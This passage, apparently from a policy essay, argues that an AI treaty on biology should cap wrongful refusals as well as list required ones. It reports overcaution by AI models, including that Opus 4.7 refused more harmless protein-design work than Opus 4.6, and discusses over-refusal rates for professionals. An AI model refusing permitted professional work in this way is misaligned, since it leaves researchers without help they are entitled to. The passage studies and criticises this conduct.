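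Restrictions in Western models have so far expanded within biology without spreading to politics. Anthropic's grew from covering help with known weapons to covering most professional biology in about a year. Opus 4.7 refused far more harmless protein-design work than Opus 4.6, although no law had changed. Even if a treaty's list of restricted topics stayed unchanged, companies afraid of penalties could block more and more of the biology around it.

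To prevent that, the treaty would need to limit wrongful refusals, as the Chinese standard does at 5%, as well as list the refusals it requires. For biology, the test would have to include professionals' work, where measured rates of wrongful refusal are highest, and a 5% limit would be too high. In the invented example, that limit would let the filter block 500,000 innocent questions to stop 95 malicious ones.
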